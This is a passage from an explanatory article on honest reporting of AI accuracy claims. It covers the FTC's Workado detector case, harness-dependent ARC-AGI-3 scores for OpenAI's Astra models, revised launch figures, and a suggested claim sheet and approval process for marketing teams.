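A company can correct for luck without waiting for a leaderboard to change its rules, by using one test to choose the version, testing the winner again on new questions, and publishing only the second result. In the chatbot example, the second score would average 80%. But retesting wouldn't have solved the Maverick problem, because voters really did prefer the experimental version and would probably have preferred it again in a second round.

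### Workado's 98%

Workado advertised its AI Content Detector, which was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, announced a complaint against the company and a proposed settlement. According to the FTC, independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, which the agency's consumer protection director compared to a coin toss.

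The main alleged fault was that the training data didn't suit the customers. Workado claimed to have developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the complaint, the company had trained it only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT and hadn't tested it adequately (Inside Global Tech, 2025). These remain allegations, since Workado settled the case.

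Even a correct figure for academic writing would have misled most buyers. Suppose the detector were 98% accurate on academic text and 53% accurate on everything else. If a tenth of a website owner's texts were academic, the detector's overall accuracy would be 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 53%, or 57.5%.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates the final order to 28 August 2025. The order bars Workado from making any claim about how well an AI detector works unless the claim is not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it at the time. A test run after an advertisement appeared would come too late to support it. The company must also keep its evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the FTC a compliance report after one year and in each of the next three years. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

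The order against Workado sets no minimum accuracy. The company could lawfully advertise a detector that is right 60% of the time if it had good evidence for that figure and said what kind of text the figure covered. The order binds only Workado, but the underlying ban on deceptive advertising applies to other companies too.

### One model with scores of 70.3% and 100%

A result can mislead even when the product, the test and the number are all genuine. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. These results come from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, and are given in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model must work out the goal and the rules by playing.

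ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups in its account of the previous Astra model, from September. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and to condense long conversations. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models, while the adapted one shows what a developer can achieve with those features.

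In September, the choice of setup affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the standard setup, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the adapted setup, it ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run with the standard setup.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement, gave the 99.9% in its opening paragraph and mentioned the adapted setup in a footnote. Its results table put that figure beside 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard setup, and admits that the outlet had repeated the comparison without this caveat. OpenAI's chart did include a note estimating that Sol would score about 30% with the adapted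 setup, according to a commenter who quotes it in the Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra*, posted by kibae.

| Comparison | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with the standard setup | 62.7% | 7.8% | 8.0 |
| Both with the adapted setup | 99.9% | about 30% (OpenAI's estimate) | 3.3 |
| Different setups, as in OpenAI's table | 99.9% | 7.8% | 12.8 |

Astra was much better in either fair comparison, so OpenAI had little need for the unfair one.

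After the September launch, ARC Prize promised to report the two setups separately and label every result. But the dated list in its *Results* shows 100.00% for GPT-6.2 without naming a setup, in the same column as 7.78% for GPT-5.6. A marketing employee who copied from that list could repeat the mistake.

An honest announcement of the November result needs only a few sentences:

> GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, which is the same for every company's model, and 100% with a setup that uses OpenAI's own features for long conversations. ARC Prize reported both results in November 2026. The 70.3% score is the one to compare with other models' standard scores.

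It should also give the reasoning effort for each figure, perhaps in a note below. Even a headline can include the essential point. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) puts the standard score first in the headline and then mentions the much higher result with an adapter.

### Published scores that kept changing

OpenAI's September announcement also shows why a published figure needs a date. Forlini compared saved copies of the page and found that the figures for five measures had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. The mathematics score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and was back at 87.8% in a later copy of the page. Some changes helped competitors, including higher health scores for two Claude models.

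OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version, the surrounding software and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because these details are often still shifting just before a launch. He wants companies to state what changed when they revise a score. OpenAI now does this for one cybersecurity result. Its page lists 5.5% for Sol, and a footnote gives the 11.5% the model scored in a run that hit fewer limits.

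Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected that companies rerun tests under different conditions until the number improves. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 result is a mild example. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the published 99.9% matches the result at high effort. OpenAI disclosed the practice, stating on the page that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Choosing the best of six settings still inflates a score, as choosing the best of several versions does, but here the settings differed by only about three points.

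Reuel and Hardy also complained that Astra's system card didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't judge how precise the 4.2% figure is. If the test had 500 items, the 95% interval would run from under 3% to over 6%.

Companies also need evidence for superlatives. OpenAI's announcement began by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but its own table placed Astra fourth of six models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability, behind three Anthropic models. Astra led on many other tests, and OpenAI could easily have defended a claim to the highest score on those.

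### What marketing staff need with a result

A marketing team can't find most of these problems by looking at a score. Whoever hands over the result should therefore attach a short claim sheet. This one is for an invented AI-text detector:

| Item | Entry | The case that shows why |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Detector 2.3, on sale since 4 May 2026 | Meta entered one Maverick and released another |
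| Setup | Default settings; passages of at least 300 words | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% or 100% |
| Date | Tested on 11 May 2026 | OpenAI's figures changed within hours |
| Population | 1,200 English passages from blogs, news sites and student essays, half of them by AI | Workado's detector did far worse outside academic writing |
| Result and uncertainty | 1,092 correct (91%; 95% interval 89% to 93%) | Identical Aya models scored 17 points apart |
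| Versions tried | Five; staff chose the best, then tested it on new passages | Meta tried 27 versions in private |
| Permitted wording | "In our May 2026 test of 1,200 English passages, half written by AI, Detector 2.3 classified 91% correctly" | Meta's label was accurate but left out the main point |
| Expiry | 11 August 2026, or the next change to the detector, if sooner | The released Maverick ranked 30 places lower |

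A small edit to the permitted wording can change the claim. "Catches 91% of AI text" sounds almost the same but may be false, because a detector that recognised 85% of the AI passages and 97% of the human ones could still have an overall accuracy of 91%. The sheet should list a few such forbidden versions next to the permitted one, since a copywriter with little space will want to shorten the sentence.

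An advertisement can leave some of this out. A poster might print "91% correct in our May 2026 test of English blogs, news and essays" and an address for the details. The kinds of text tested have to stay on the poster, because a buyer who wants to check poems or Spanish text would otherwise think the figure applied to them. The interval can go on the web page, provided the advertisement doesn't rely on a difference smaller than the uncertainty.

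### Who approves a claim and who withdraws it

Marketing staff should propose the wording of an advertising claim but not approve it. The owner of the evaluation can confirm that the wording matches the result, and the product manager can confirm that customers get the tested version and settings. A lawyer or compliance officer can judge what an ordinary reader would take the advertisement to mean and whether the evidence is already on file. The lawyer or compliance officer should make the final decision, because the evaluation owner and product manager may want the product to look good.

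A large company also needs someone to look at all the figures together. At OpenAI, according to Forlini, different research teams calculate the scores and report them to a central team for publication. Each team's figure could be correct, but the finished table could still compare results from different setups. The central team is best placed to notice this, so it should have the power to hold back a table.

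The person who approves a claim should also be able to withdraw it immediately, without anyone else's approval. To do so, they must know when the product changes, so the company should link each claim to the version it describes, for example in a register of test results like the one Srivastava proposes for authorising systems. When engineers release a new version, the claim goes on hold until somebody repeats the test or confirms that the change can't affect the result. The clinic's 88% figure for its booking assistant would go on hold as soon as engineers repaired the calendar fault.

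Advertising an accuracy figure requires a different standard of proof from raising a regression alarm. Suppose Detector 2.4 classifies 1,074 of 1,200 new passages correctly, or 89.5%. A fall of this size from 91% could easily be chance, so engineers may reasonably decide not to roll back the update. But the company can't advertise 91% for version 2.4, because no test of that version produced that result. It should publish 89.5%. The old figure with its old date would be literally true, but buyers would think it described the detector now on sale.

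An expiry date is useful even when the product stays the same, because changes in people's writing and in the AI models a detector has to recognise can make it less accurate.

After a company corrects a claim on its web page, the old figure may still appear in sales presentations, app stores, resellers' catalogues and news articles. The claim sheet should list every place where the company has used the figure, and the approver should send each of them a correction with the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change. If customers bought the product because of a seriously wrong claim, the company should write to them directly, as Workado had to, but without waiting for a regulator's order.
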